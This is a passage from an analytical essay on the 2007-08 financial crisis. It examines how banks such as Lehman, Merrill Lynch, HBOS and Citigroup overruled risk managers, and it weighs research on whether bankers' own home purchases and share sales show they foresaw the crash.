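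Lehman's accounts are harder to reconcile with an honest mistake. At the end of reporting periods, the firm used a device called Repo 105 to move assets, up to $50 billion by 2008, off its balance sheet for a few days so that its leverage looked lower. Some of its executives called this a "gimmick". The firm did not tell its board or the public. Valukas found enough evidence to support claims against Fuld and three chief financial officers over misleading financial statements. People who disguise a firm's debts must think the true figure would alarm outsiders. Those who did so at Lehman may still have thought the outsiders would be wrong, and seen the disguise as a way to survive until prices recovered.

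Lehman's leaders could also draw on experience, because they had taken more risk during earlier downturns, including that of 2001 and 2002, and had done well. If a risk manager had objected then, the objection would have looked timid afterwards, and no court would have appointed an examiner to study it. Inquiries begin with failures, so they cannot show how often overruled warnings turn out to be wrong. Suppose risk managers at 100 banks give the same warning, every bank ignores it, and ten of the banks fail. Ten inquiries will each find an ignored warning, and the case against the executives will look overwhelming, but nobody will have examined the 90 banks that ignored the warning and survived. Economists have tried to fill this gap by comparing risk officers across many banks.

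### Merrill Lynch

Merrill Lynch's worst losses came from super senior tranches of CDOs, which made its holdings more like those of UBS than Lehman's. Jeffrey Kronthal, who oversaw the mortgage and CDO business, had tried to limit how much of its own CDOs the firm kept. Merrill removed him in the summer of 2006 and put the business under Osman Semerci, whose background was in selling derivatives. Its CDO holdings then grew rapidly.

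Merrill bypassed John Breit, an experienced risk manager, who stayed at the firm but no longer had oversight of the mortgage positions. In the autumn of 2007 the chief executive, Stanley O'Neal, asked him to estimate the losses, and Breit's figure was far higher than the trading desk had suggested. In October Merrill wrote down $7.9 billion on CDOs and subprime mortgages, and O'Neal left.

If O'Neal had to ask a sidelined employee how much his firm was losing, he probably had not fully understood the risks it was taking. This fits the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's view that Merrill's senior executives may not have understood what they were creating. But they were partly responsible for their ignorance, because the firm had moved aside people who might have told them sooner. Bank of America bought Merrill before it could go bankrupt, so no court-appointed examiner went through its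 e-mails, as one did at Lehman. The account of Merrill therefore relies more on the memories of people who lost influence, and they have reason to remember having been right.

### HBOS

HBOS, formed by the 2001 merger of the Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, was Britain's largest mortgage lender. In the autumn of 2008 it needed a takeover by Lloyds TSB and money from the British government to survive. In February 2009 its former head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, told a House of Commons committee that he had warned the board years earlier. He said that HBOS had been growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its eagerness to sell.

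The chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed Moore in late 2004. The new head of risk came from the bank's sales side and, according to Moore, had never worked as a risk manager. HBOS said it had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate Moore's claims at the time, and that KPMG had found no merit in them. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it was not fully independent. Crosby, who had since become deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator, denied the allegations but resigned from that post.

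Moore's warning only loosely matches how HBOS collapsed. His job was to see that the bank followed the regulator's rules, and he worried most about how its branches sold products to ordinary customers. The heaviest losses came from loans to businesses, many of them in commercial property. He was right that the bank's controls were too weak for its growth, but he did not predict where the losses would occur.

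In *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards put HBOS's losses on corporate lending at about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011. It described a bank where the divisions that made the loans held the power and the central risk function had little standing, so risk managers could be ineffective without being dismissed. Successive heads of risk lacked experience in risk management and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank, which gave them a reason not to make enemies there.

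Two British regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, published their own report on HBOS in 2015. They held the board ultimately responsible and found that its members knew too little about banking to challenge the executives. A risk manager who wanted to appeal over the chief executive's head would have had to convince directors who knew less about lending than the executives they were supposed to restrain. The regulators also criticised their predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, for trusting the bank's senior managers too readily.

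## Competitive pressure: testimony from Citigroup and the banks that held back

In July 2007 Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about leveraged loans, which private equity firms used to buy companies, though people often repeat the line as a confession about subprime mortgages. According to the newspaper's account, which Time quoted, Prince denied that Citigroup was pulling back from this lending. He expected the boom to end at some point, but thought there was too much money available for the trouble in subprime mortgages to disrupt it.

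If competition really forced Citigroup to keep taking risks, a stronger risk manager or a different bonus scheme would have made little difference. Prince's claim is therefore worth checking against what Citigroup did and what its competitors avoided.

### Prince's explanation

A bank that finances a buyout promises the money first and sells most of the loan to investors later. If investors no longer want the loan by then, the bank has to lend the money itself. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In* describes how the terms of these loans loosened during the boom. Some borrowers could pay interest by taking on more debt, and others were exempt from the usual limits on how much else they could borrow. Many banks also gave up clauses that would have let them withdraw if markets worsened. When investors stopped buying in the summer of 2007, the banks had to keep the loans.

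Prince told the commission that private equity firms had been driving very hard bargains after years of low interest rates. "It was not credible for one institution to unilaterally back away," he said, so he had suggested that regulators tighten lending standards for all the banks. Bill Thomas, the commission's vice chairman, compared Prince to a lemming, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Credit Writedowns' *Citigroup’s Chuck Prince confirms that risky behaviour drives out prudent*.

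A memoir by Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, offers some support for Prince's account. Paulson recalled that at a dinner in June 2007, Prince asked whether regulators could order the banks not to take such risks. That fits with Prince feeling trapped, and he asked before the losses gave him a reason to make excuses.

Competition is a weaker explanation for Citigroup's mortgage losses. According to Bruno (2010), in *Images of the day*, Prince and Robert Rubin, a senior adviser and board member, said they learned only late that the bank held $43 billion of high-risk securities. Prince cannot have felt forced by competition to keep securities he did not know about. He resigned in November 2007, on the day Citigroup announced write-downs of $8 billion to $11 billion, according to Mother Jones' *Citi’s Fallen Gurus Repent*.

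Other lenders did not behave as if they wanted a common rule. In late 2005 federal regulators proposed guidance on the riskier kinds of mortgage, and the American Bankers Association replied that the regulators had overstated the danger. Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender, moved to a regulator it considered less intrusive. But the guidance did not cover independent mortgage companies, so lenders who disliked the race for business had less reason to welcome it than a rule that slowed everyone down. Susan Bies, then a Federal Reserve governor, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that officials had worried about putting the banks they regulated at a disadvantage.

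### Richard Bowen's warnings

At a lower level of Citigroup, Richard Bowen saw how competition affected lending standards. He was a chief underwriter in the consumer lending group, where his staff of more than 220 checked home loans that the bank bought from other lenders. In *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (Bowen, 2010), he recalled quarterly memos praising employees for growth. The bank had risen from 13th in the mortgage industry in 2001 to third by the third quarter of 2006.

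Citigroup bought about $50 billion a year of prime loans, which are loans to borrowers with good credit. It let the original lenders approve the loans on its behalf, and Bowen's staff checked a small sample after the purchase. Citigroup then sold most of the loans, mainly to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and promised that they met its standards. The buyers could make Citigroup take back any that did not.

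Bank policy required Bowen's reviewers to agree with at least 95% of the original approvals, and monthly reports indicated that they did. In mid-2006 he discovered that the 95% included files missing required documents, such as proof of income. Only 40% of the loans had passed outright. 55% lacked documents and 5% failed the bank's policy, so 60% were defective. By 2007 the defective share was over 80%.

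A missing document does not mean that a borrower will default, so these percentages are a better guide to how many loans buyers could return than to how many would default. Bowen's evidence also does not support his assumption that the government-insured loans his staff had not checked had the same 70% defect rate as the sample they had. The sample covered only borrowers with credit scores below 550, who were probably riskier than the rest.

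His evidence about subprime loans bears more directly on competition. Before Citigroup bought a large pool of these loans, its policy required underwriters to examine a sample and approve at least 90% of it. When sellers complained that Citigroup's competitors were less strict, the bank's risk officers often told the underwriters to apply the seller's standards instead. In one pool from New Century, 93% of the loans passed by New Century's standards, but only 83% would have passed by Citigroup's.

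In another case, underwriters rejected 716 loans in a pool of more than $300 million from Merrill Lynch, and a risk officer personally changed 260 of the rejections to approvals. Citigroup also bought a $320 million pool with an approval rate of 72%. In *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness*, the former bank regulator Black (2015) quotes the commission's finding that Citigroup bought "stated product" (loans to borrowers whose incomes nobody had verified) to "stay in business".

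In Bowen's account, the risk managers did the overruling themselves, rather than being overruled by executives as they had been at Lehman. This is hard to reconcile with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010). Prince said that almost his first act as chief executive, in 2003, was to make the risk department independent of the business units, so that its pay did not depend on their profits or volumes. But according to Bowen, the consumer lending group's chief risk officer reported to the head of that group and had only a secondary reporting line to a risk officer outside it.

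Bowen began warning managers in June 2006 and continued through 2007. His manager, Owen Davis, was also alarmed and passed warnings up to the group's chief risk officer. Around the end of 2006 the bank gave Davis's responsibilities to other managers, and he retired the following year.

On 3 November 2007, the day before an emergency board meeting, Bowen e-mailed Rubin and the bank's chief financial officer, chief auditor and chief risk officer. He asked for an investigation by people outside the consumer lending group. Three days later a company lawyer phoned and told him, in effect, to wait for the company to call him. Nobody contacted him again until January. Bowen suspected that executives did not want the details before they had certified the bank's internal controls for the year.

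In February 2008 Citigroup took away the last of his underwriting duties and placed him on paid leave. He gave the SEC more than 1,000 pages of documents and testified for two days, but did not hear from the agency again.

Bowen wrote his testimony from memory, and an employee who has lost his position may judge his former managers harshly. But his warnings dated from before the losses, and his own manager had shared them. The warnings do not show what Prince knew. In the e-mail to Rubin, which CBS News quoted, Bowen wrote that top audit and finance executives had not heard about or recognised the failures.

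### Goldman Sachs

In mid-2006 Goldman Sachs also had a bet of about $6 billion on subprime mortgages. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate subcommittee's report, describes how managers and traders met that September to discuss whether to get out or "double down", although the mortgage department was already pessimistic.

On 14 December, after Goldman's mortgage traders had lost money for ten days in a row, the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called a meeting of traders, executives and risk staff. They disagreed about where the market was heading, but falling prices worried them enough to get "closer to home" by cutting the firm's exposure. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Early 2007* describes them as willing to sell even at a loss. The next day the head of the mortgage department told his team to reduce its holdings and get out of losing bets on rising house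 prices, according to Truthout's *Goldman Didn’t Tell SEC About Mortgage Moves for Months*. Viniar wrote in an e-mail that he also wanted Goldman to be in a position to profit from the further distress he expected in the market.

Goldman's leaders could make this decision without predicting the crash. They treated ten days of losses as a sign that their view might be wrong, and acted before they knew whether it was. UBS's senior managers did not fully know what their bank held until eight months later.

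But Goldman kept creating mortgage securities and CDOs and selling them to clients. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that from late 2006 through most of 2007, Goldman did not tell those clients it was betting that the same market would fall. Buyers lost a great deal of money on many of the securities. In 2010 Goldman paid $550 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in one CDO.

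The example shows that a bank could compete for mortgage fees without keeping the risk, but not that every bank could have done so at once. Each sale needed a buyer, and if Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS had all tried to sell in December 2006, prices would probably have collapsed sooner.

Goldman was also still making buyout loans, the business Prince was talking about. In April 2007 it joined Citigroup, Lehman, Merrill Lynch and others in financing the buyout of the payments company First Data, one of the largest deals of its kind. This gives some support to Prince's view that a big bank could not easily stop lending for buyouts.

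### JPMorgan

JPMorgan Chase is a better example of a bank that gave up some business. Its staff had helped to develop the modern CDO in the late 1990s, so they knew the super senior tranche well. In her 2009 book *Fool's Gold*, the journalist Gillian Tett described how they tried the technique on mortgages and became uneasy because they had too little data on how home loans would default together. Later, when competitors were making large profits from mortgage CDOs, JPMorgan's managers asked why their bank was not. Their specialists could not see how the deals made money after covering the cost of the super senior tranche's risk.

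In late 2006 the bank also began to reduce its subprime holdings, after the staff who collected its mortgage payments noticed that more borrowers were falling behind. It still sold some CDOs, and in 2011 it paid $153.6 million to settle SEC charges over one sold in 2007.

At the rates UBS charged for CDOs built from lower-rated tranches, a bank that turned down twenty $1 billion deals in a year would have given up roughly $250 million to $300 million in fees. JPMorgan, which made a profit of $14.4 billion in 2006, could have lost that much revenue without endangering the bank. The head of a bond department would have felt the loss far more, especially if competitors were reporting record results. Much of the pressure may have come from such comparisons with competitors, and a chief executive could have chosen to give them less weight.

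JPMorgan and Goldman also received public help. In October 2008 the government put $25 billion into JPMorgan and $10 billion into Goldman. It pressed the largest banks to accept the money together, so taking it does not prove that they needed it. Citigroup, by contrast, needed $45 billion to stay afloat, according to ABC News (2010). But Goldman also received $12.9 billion from AIG after the government rescued the insurer, and nobody knows how Goldman or JPMorgan would have fared if the government had let the rest of the system fail.

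### Eleven firms compared

The Senior Supervisors Group reviewed eleven firms. Some had recognised the growing risks and reduced them, some had recognised and accepted them, and others had not recognised them in time.

Managers at the more successful firms shared information more widely. Some of these firms had identified the main risks by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still fairly cheap. Some used what their consumer lending businesses knew about defaults to decide how many mortgage securities to hold for future CDOs. At firms that did badly, one department might know that lending standards were slipping while another kept buying the loans.

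The better firms also questioned how they valued their holdings. They distrusted the rating agencies and employed their own experts to assess the underlying loans. After the trouble began, they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to test its price. If a bank valued a tranche at 100 but could sell a little of it for only 80, the rest was probably worth less than the bank's accounts showed. Weaker firms kept valuing super senior tranches at or near full price while the underlying mortgages deteriorated.

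The better firms compared several measures of risk, sometimes including a position's face value, which does not depend on a model. Some weaker firms assumed, as UBS had, that a super senior tranche would be as stable as a AAA-rated corporate bond.

The supervisors found that stronger and weaker firms differed in how much risk managers dealt with the people running the business. They did not find that the weaker firms' risk departments lacked independence. Prince's reform of Citigroup's reporting lines may therefore have addressed only part of the problem. At the hearing where he testified, members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quoted minutes of a 2007 supervisors' meeting about a firm whose decentralised structure had "created silos" and whose senior managers had not fully appreciated the risk of its buyout loans or its super senior tranches.

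### How much choice the banks had

The supervisors' findings on buyout lending are the most direct evidence against Prince's claim. Several firms saw the same loosening of terms as their competitors but cut back, and they avoided serious trouble. Leaving the business might have been too costly, as Prince said, but a bank could also make fewer loans or refuse the worst terms. Lehman had turned down some large deals for years before its executives stopped enforcing their cap.

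Competition gave banks even less reason to hold huge amounts of super senior CDOs. UBS wanted to catch up with its rivals in bond trading, but its survival didn't depend on doing so. The Senior Supervisors Group observed that firms with large unexpected losses had often been under pressure to expand quickly or defend a leading position. As theories of herding would suggest, this pressure may have worked mainly by making banks feel that they had to grow quickly and would lose out if they were cautious, even when they could have held back without serious harm.

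These comparisons cannot establish which practices saved a bank. Prager (2012), in *The Financial Crisis of 2007/8*, argues that luck, not skill, determined which firms collapsed. If supervisors examined twenty practices that had no effect, and a coin toss decided whether each of eleven firms followed each practice, there would be a 49% chance that at least one practice would correctly sort nine or more of the firms into good and bad. The real supervisors had reasons to think the practices they examined mattered, but when they judged how well the firms were run, they already knew which ones had lost money.

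The Senior Supervisors Group did not name the firms in its comparison either, so outsiders cannot check it. The comparison stopped at the end of 2007, when Lehman had just reported a record annual profit. The group's later report, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, dealt with firms that had relied too heavily on being able to keep borrowing, a weakness a bank could have even if it had avoided subprime mortgages.

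The banks that held back also look better because of their timing. Goldman began selling in December 2006, and the main index of subprime securities fell sharply within about two months, so Goldman's leaders never had to defend years of lower profits. If a bank had made the same decision in 2003, its competitors would have prospered for more than three years before the market fell. The bank's chief executive might have lost the job before the crash, and a successor might have bought the securities.

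## What bankers did with their own money

Bankers' private finances are better evidence of what they expected than their banks' holdings, which also reflected pay and competition. Economists have studied bankers' homes and their shares in banks, and have disagreed about the findings.

Johnson (2011), in *What Did Bank CEOs Know And When Did They Know It?*, framed the dispute as whether bank executives were fools who did not understand the risks or knaves who understood them fairly well and carried on because of their pay. Johnson thought new data on executives' share sales favoured the view that they were knaves, but the data on homes mostly support the opposite view.

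### Homes

Cheng and colleagues chose a sample of 400 people who worked with mortgage securities from the 1,760 registrants for the American Securitization Forum's 2006 conference, the largest in the industry. They gave extra weight to firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman, Citigroup and AIG. Most of the people in the sample were vice presidents, senior vice presidents or managing directors. Their work included pricing and trading mortgage securities, so they were well placed to notice if something was wrong with the housing market.

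Many Americans were buying homes in those years, so the researchers needed other groups to compare with the mortgage staff. They chose 400 equity analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. To represent wealthy people in general, the researchers added 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to the mortgage staff by age and place of work. They then used public property records to trace the homes each person owned between 2000 and 2010.

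Someone who was sure that prices would collapse should have sold a home, or moved to a cheaper one, between 2004 and 2006. But moving house is a nuisance, and even a person who recognises a bubble cannot know when it will burst. The researchers therefore also looked for caution, which would have meant not buying a second home or trading up to a more expensive one. They set first homes aside, since people often buy those because of their stage of life. The rates per 100 homeowners were:

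| Year | Sold a home without replacing it: mortgage staff | Analysts | Lawyers | Bought a second or more expensive home: mortgage staff | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

Over the three years, mortgage staff made 9.4 sales per 100 homeowners, compared with 13.4 for analysts and 11.3 for lawyers. If one in ten of the mortgage staff had sold a home because they foresaw the crash, they would have added about ten sales per 100 homeowners, roughly doubling the total. One in fifty would have added only two, too few to distinguish from chance. The figures are therefore evidence against widespread foresight, but a few individuals may still have foreseen the crash.

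The mortgage staff were not cautious buyers either. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that mortgage staff made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners in 2005 than analysts did. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The gaps in 2004 and 2006 were about half as big and could have been due to chance, as could every gap between mortgage staff and lawyers in all three years. The evidence that mortgage staff were more reckless than other people is therefore weaker than the evidence that they were no more careful.

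The regional pattern is harder to reconcile with the idea that mortgage staff secretly knew about the danger. House prices rose much faster in Los Angeles than in New York, so anyone who understood the danger should have been more careful in Southern California. In 2004 and 2005, mortgage staff there made about 22 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than analysts in the same region. In New York, the gap was between 5 and 6. However, the Californian comparison involved only 52 people.

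Cheng and colleagues also calculated how buying and selling homes affected each person's returns. They compared the return on a person's homes and cash between 2000 and 2010 with what the person would have earned by keeping their original homes and buying no others. Trading lowered returns by 3.8 percentage points for mortgage staff and by about 2 points for each of the other two groups. They assumed everyone had enough cash to buy every home outright, which made all the losses look small. In a supplement to the paper, they halved that cash, and the adjusted gap between mortgage staff and analysts rose from 2.7 to 5.5 points.

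Among the mortgage staff, 161 worked for firms that issued mortgage securities and 239 for firms that invested in them. The issuers' staff did about 6 points worse with their own homes than the investors' staff, although they should have done better if issuers had known the securities were bad. People at the firms whose shares fell most in the crisis also did worse than people at the firms whose shares held up best.

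Mortgage staff sold homes somewhat faster than analysts in 2007 and 2008. Cheng and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to identify who had left a job in those years. Mortgage staff made 11.5 more sales a year per 100 homeowners than analysts among people who had left a job, but only 1.2 more among those who had not. Many of the sellers probably sold because they had bought homes they could not afford without their jobs, rather than to get out of a falling market.

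### Reasons to buy a house in a bubble

People also buy houses to live in. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* pointed out that some investors who made fortunes from the crash had bought expensive property before it. John Paulson paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, who also bet against mortgages, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman failed. He never lived in it and later sold it for just over $5 million.

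These examples show that a purchase does not prove that the buyer was optimistic, but they are a weaker objection to a study that compares groups. Mortgage staff and equity analysts presumably had similar tastes in houses, so mortgage staff should have bought less than the analysts if they had known about the bubble. Paulson could also lose a house's entire value without much harm to his fortune. The mortgage staff paid an average of about $760,000 for a home and reported an average income of about $350,000 when they bought, so a bad purchase would have done them more financial harm.

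A better objection is that the incomes of mortgage staff were rising faster, and people with more money buy more houses. The average income on their mortgage applications rose by 37% from before the boom to during it, compared with 16% for analysts. But mortgage staff who expected a crash should also have expected to lose their bonuses, and so bought cheaper homes relative to their current incomes. Cheng and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The average home that mortgage staff bought cost 3.2 times their income before the boom and 3.4 times during it, a change similar to that among analysts. This test is rough because the incomes on loan applications probably left out some pay.

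Some of the mortgage staff may have protected themselves in ways that property records do not show, such as betting against homebuilders' shares. But such bets were expensive and would not have closely tracked the price of a particular house, and not buying a second home would have been simpler. A more serious limitation is that none of these homes belonged to subprime borrowers. A trader could have expected a wave of defaults among poor households in California without expecting prices to fall in wealthy suburbs.

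The study also leaves out the chief executives. They knew less about individual mortgages than their staff did, but they decided how much risk the whole bank could take. The best available evidence about what they believed comes from their shareholdings.

### Chief executives' shares

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined 95 American banks and similar lenders. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive had shares and options in their bank worth $35.6 million, about eight times that year's pay. Many companies require their executives to hold shares, typically worth three to five times their salary. The median chief executive in the sample held shares worth more than 25 times salary, so most of this wealth was invested in their bank by choice.

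Fahlenbrach and Stulz followed 80 of these chief executives until the end of 2008, or until they left or their bank disappeared. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million, about half of what the shares had been worth. A few very large losses raised the average, and the median was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported selling no shares except those they had just acquired by exercising options. American executives must disclose contracts that protect them against a fall in their own company's shares, and the researchers found none.

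Fahlenbrach and Stulz also tested whether bank leaders took too much risk because they had too little at stake. If so, banks whose chief executives stood to lose more alongside the shareholders should have done better in the crisis, but they did worse. The researchers measured each chief executive's stake by how many dollars he or she would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%. Where this figure was one standard deviation higher, the bank's share return between July 2007 and December 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower, after adjusting for its size and some other characteristics. Stock options had no clear harmful effect, and neither did cash bonuses after the same adjustments.

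They suggested that chief executives had taken risks they thought would benefit shareholders, and had been wrong. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Shareholders of a highly leveraged bank can gain from a reckless gamble, so a chief executive whose interests match theirs has a reason to take it. Some chief executives may also have had large holdings by 2006 because they had taken risks that made their banks grow quickly and raised the share price.

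A chief executive's decision to keep shares is weaker evidence of confidence than a trader's decision to buy a second home. Executives have to report their trades, and investors in a bank that relies on short-term borrowing might panic if its leader sold everything. A worried chief executive could therefore have kept the shares to avoid causing the collapse they feared.

### Cash taken out before the crash

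James Cayne of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld of Lehman became the standard examples of bankers who had gone down with their firms. Each held shares that lost more than $900 million from their peak in early 2007. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that these losses were only part of the story, because both men had been turning shares into cash for years. They used official filings to add up what the top five executives at each firm had received between 2000 and 2008, leaving out salaries. In millions of January 2009 dollars, rounded, they found:

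| | Bear Stearns, top five | Cayne alone | Lehman, top five | Fuld alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 88 | 164 | 62 |
| Net cash from share sales | 1,106 | 289 | 850 | 461 |
| Value left after the collapse | 29 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 388 | 1,014 | 523 |
| Holdings at the start of the period | 798 | 360 | 601 | 301 |

The five executives at Bear Stearns ended the period about $660 million ahead, and the five at Lehman about $410 million. Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money at Bear Stearns and all of it at Lehman. Neither firm took back any of the bonuses it had paid for profits that later turned into losses.

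The two chief executives fared very differently, which the group totals don't show. Fuld came out $222 million ahead of his position in 2000, but Cayne gained only $28 million, or 8% in nine years. Cayne also kept about twice as many shares as he had sold since 2000, which suggests he wasn't trying to get his money out before a crash.

### Why regular selling does not reveal foresight

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's facts are compatible with those in *The Wages of Failure*. Suppose a bank gives an executive $10 million of shares every year for eight years. The executive sells half of each year's shares and keeps the rest, and the share price stays the same until the bank fails. By then the executive has collected $40 million in cash, and the failure wipes out the $40 million of shares the executive kept. Fahlenbrach and Stulz would record the $40 million loss, while Bebchuk and colleagues would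 record a $40 million gain from the sales.

An executive who sold half of their shares before the bank failed may have had no idea that it was in danger. People who receive much of their pay in shares have to sell some to spend it, and it is prudent for them not to keep all their savings in their employer's stock. An executive who foresaw the failure would have sold the other half too. Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives did not see the collapse coming, because in 2007 the executives kept shares they were free to sell.

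But selling shares did weaken the executive's reason to be careful. If the bank fails, this executive loses half of the $80 million in shares, while an outside investor who never sold loses everything. The executive also benefits each year from a higher share price, even if the bank raised it by taking a risk that will only show up later. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore argue that the pay at both firms gave executives an incentive to take excessive risks, but they do not claim to have shown that anyone acted on it.

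*Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2011) examines data on chief executives at 14 large financial firms, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and AIG. Between 2000 and 2008, they bought their own firms' shares on the open market 73 times and sold shares 2,048 times. They made $1,771 million from trading, after subtracting the cost of purchases and of exercising options, and received another $891 million in salaries and bonuses. The total of $2,662 million was $649 million more than they lost on their shares in 2008.

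Bhagat and Bolton reasoned that if the risk had been unforeseen, chief executives and long-term shareholders should both have lost money over the whole period. If pay had led chief executives to take bad risks knowingly, they should have come out ahead while shareholders lost. Because the chief executives did come out ahead, Bhagat and Bolton concluded that pay had led to excessive risk-taking.

This test cannot separate the two explanations, because the unsuspecting executive in the example above would also come out ahead. The result also depends on counting $891 million in salaries and bonuses. Without it, the chief executives made $242 million less from trading than they lost in 2008. On this measure, Goldman Sachs was one of only four firms whose chief executives came out behind, although it had recognised the danger in mortgages and cut its exposure in December 2006. The published version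 of the paper, *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2014), was more careful, stating that the incentives created by pay "are correlated with" excessive risk-taking rather than that they led to it.

### When the selling speeded up

A change in how quickly executives sold their shares is better evidence of foresight than the total they sold. At Bear Stearns, the top five executives' proceeds from share sales fell from $318 million in 2003 to $46 million in 2006 and $48 million in 2007, even though the share price peaked in January 2007. Lehman's top five made between $66 million and $93 million a year from 2000 to 2004, then $170 million in 2005, $167 million in 2006 and $116 million in 2007. Lehman's share price was rising for most of that time, which accounts for some of the increase.

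Cziraki (2011), in *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis*, divided 100 banks into three groups by how their shares performed in the crisis, then compared the trades of executives and directors at the worst-performing and best-performing banks. He found no difference in 2004 and 2005. From the middle of 2006, when American house prices began to fall, insiders at the worst-performing banks sold about 30% more than insiders at the best-performing banks. The heavier selling began at least a year before bank shares fell.

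Chief executives changed their behaviour most. Those at the worst-hit banks sold an extra 9% of their holdings in 2006, about three times their usual rate. Fahlenbrach and Stulz could not have detected these sales because they measured each chief executive's holdings at the end of 2006 and counted only later sales.

Cziraki concluded that insiders had believed in their banks' mortgage investments while house prices were rising and changed their minds when prices began to fall. His findings suggest that insiders were not caught entirely by surprise in 2007. They also raise the question of why banks such as UBS and Merrill Lynch kept adding super senior tranches after mid-2006 if insiders at the most exposed banks were already worried enough to sell their own shares.

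But the worry seems to have been mild. If selling an extra 9% of their holdings tripled their usual rate, these chief executives sold roughly 13.5% in 2006 and kept the rest. People who expected their banks to fail within two years would have sold much more. Falling house prices were also public news, and someone with no inside knowledge might have sold a few bank shares in response. Cziraki replies that insiders at the safer banks saw the same news but sold less, so those at the exposed banks must have known how much their own bank had at stake.

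### Pay and risk across firms

In *Yesterday's Heroes*, Ing-Haw Cheng, Harrison Hong and José Scheinkman found that financial firms that took more risk paid their executives more, after adjusting for firm size. According to Cziraki's account of their work, large institutional investors also tended to own a larger share of the firms that combined high pay with high risk.

This is hard to reconcile with the theory that executives were cheating their shareholders, since big investors are better able than small ones to object to a pay scheme. Those big investors may have wanted the risk. It is also unclear whether high pay encouraged executives to gamble, or whether risky firms had to pay more because their executives received much of their pay in shares that could easily become worthless.

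Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results seem to conflict with this, since they found that neither options nor cash bonuses had clearly made banks do worse in the crisis. But Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman studied executives' total pay, while Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked mainly at how an executive's wealth varied with the share price. A bank could pay its leaders heavily for taking risks even if they also stood to lose a lot if the share price fell.

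Neither study covers the traders who bought the securities. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also examined the four best-paid executives below each chief executive, and found no link between their incentives and the bank's results. These executives' median stake in the bank was about four times a year's pay, compared with eight for chief executives. A trader on a CDO desk may have had a much smaller stake relative to pay.

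### Sincere optimism and knowing recklessness

Bankers' private finances are strong evidence that most of them did not expect a crash, but weaker evidence about whether they knew there was a small chance of one. A person who knows about such a risk may still think it worth taking. Suppose a chief executive thinks the bank's shares have a 5% chance of becoming worthless in the next year and a 95% chance of returning 15%. The expected return is 0.95 × 1.15 − 1, or about 9%, so the chief executive may reasonably keep a large holding. But a 5% chance of failure every year would be alarming for the bank's lenders, its employees and the wider economy.

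Bankers' home purchases are also an imperfect test of whether they saw the risk. Lehman's forecasts of August 2005 put the chance of a meltdown in house prices at 5%, but implied that prices would rise by about 5% a year on average. A trader who believed those forecasts could sensibly have bought a second home while helping to build securities that a meltdown would wipe out.

Cheng and colleagues partly dealt with this problem. Homeowners who fear a rare crash can pass much of the risk to their mortgage lender by borrowing a larger share of the price, or by buying in a state where lenders have little power to pursue a borrower's other assets after a default. Mortgage staff did neither noticeably more than analysts, and the typical loan in each group stayed near 80% of the price. This suggests that most mortgage staff were not privately worried about even a small chance of a crash. Nobody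 has similar evidence for chief executives.

Some people at the top of the banks, and some traders, may therefore have gambled knowingly. The typical mortgage banker was much more likely to be sincerely optimistic, though that optimism may still have been a motivated belief.

Motivated belief, unlike simple neglect of the danger, implies that mortgage staff should have been more optimistic than comparable people outside the business. The comparison with equity analysts, the poor results of people who worked for issuers and the eager buying in California all support motivated belief, but the comparison with lawyers gives little support. Optimists may also have been more likely to choose a career in mortgages, in which case their optimism led them to the job rather than the job making them optimistic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot identify why mortgage staff failed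 to see the danger.

Motivated belief can also explain the share sales. Executives who sold shares every year had a financial reason to hope that bad news about mortgages was wrong, and they showed that they believed it was wrong by leaving most of their wealth in the bank. When house prices began to fall in 2006 and the news became harder to dismiss, they could have sold a little more than usual without admitting to themselves or anyone else that the bank's strategy was failing. But motivated belief could account for either selling or not selling, so the share data give little reason to prefer this explanation.

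Bhagat and Bolton proposed paying senior bankers' bonuses only in shares and options that they could not cash in until two to four years after leaving the job. This would have stopped Fuld from taking out hundreds of millions of dollars before Lehman failed, and might have restrained bankers who knew they were gambling. It would probably have done less to restrain a mortgage trader who was already using their own savings to buy a second home in California.

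## Statistical studies of chief risk officers

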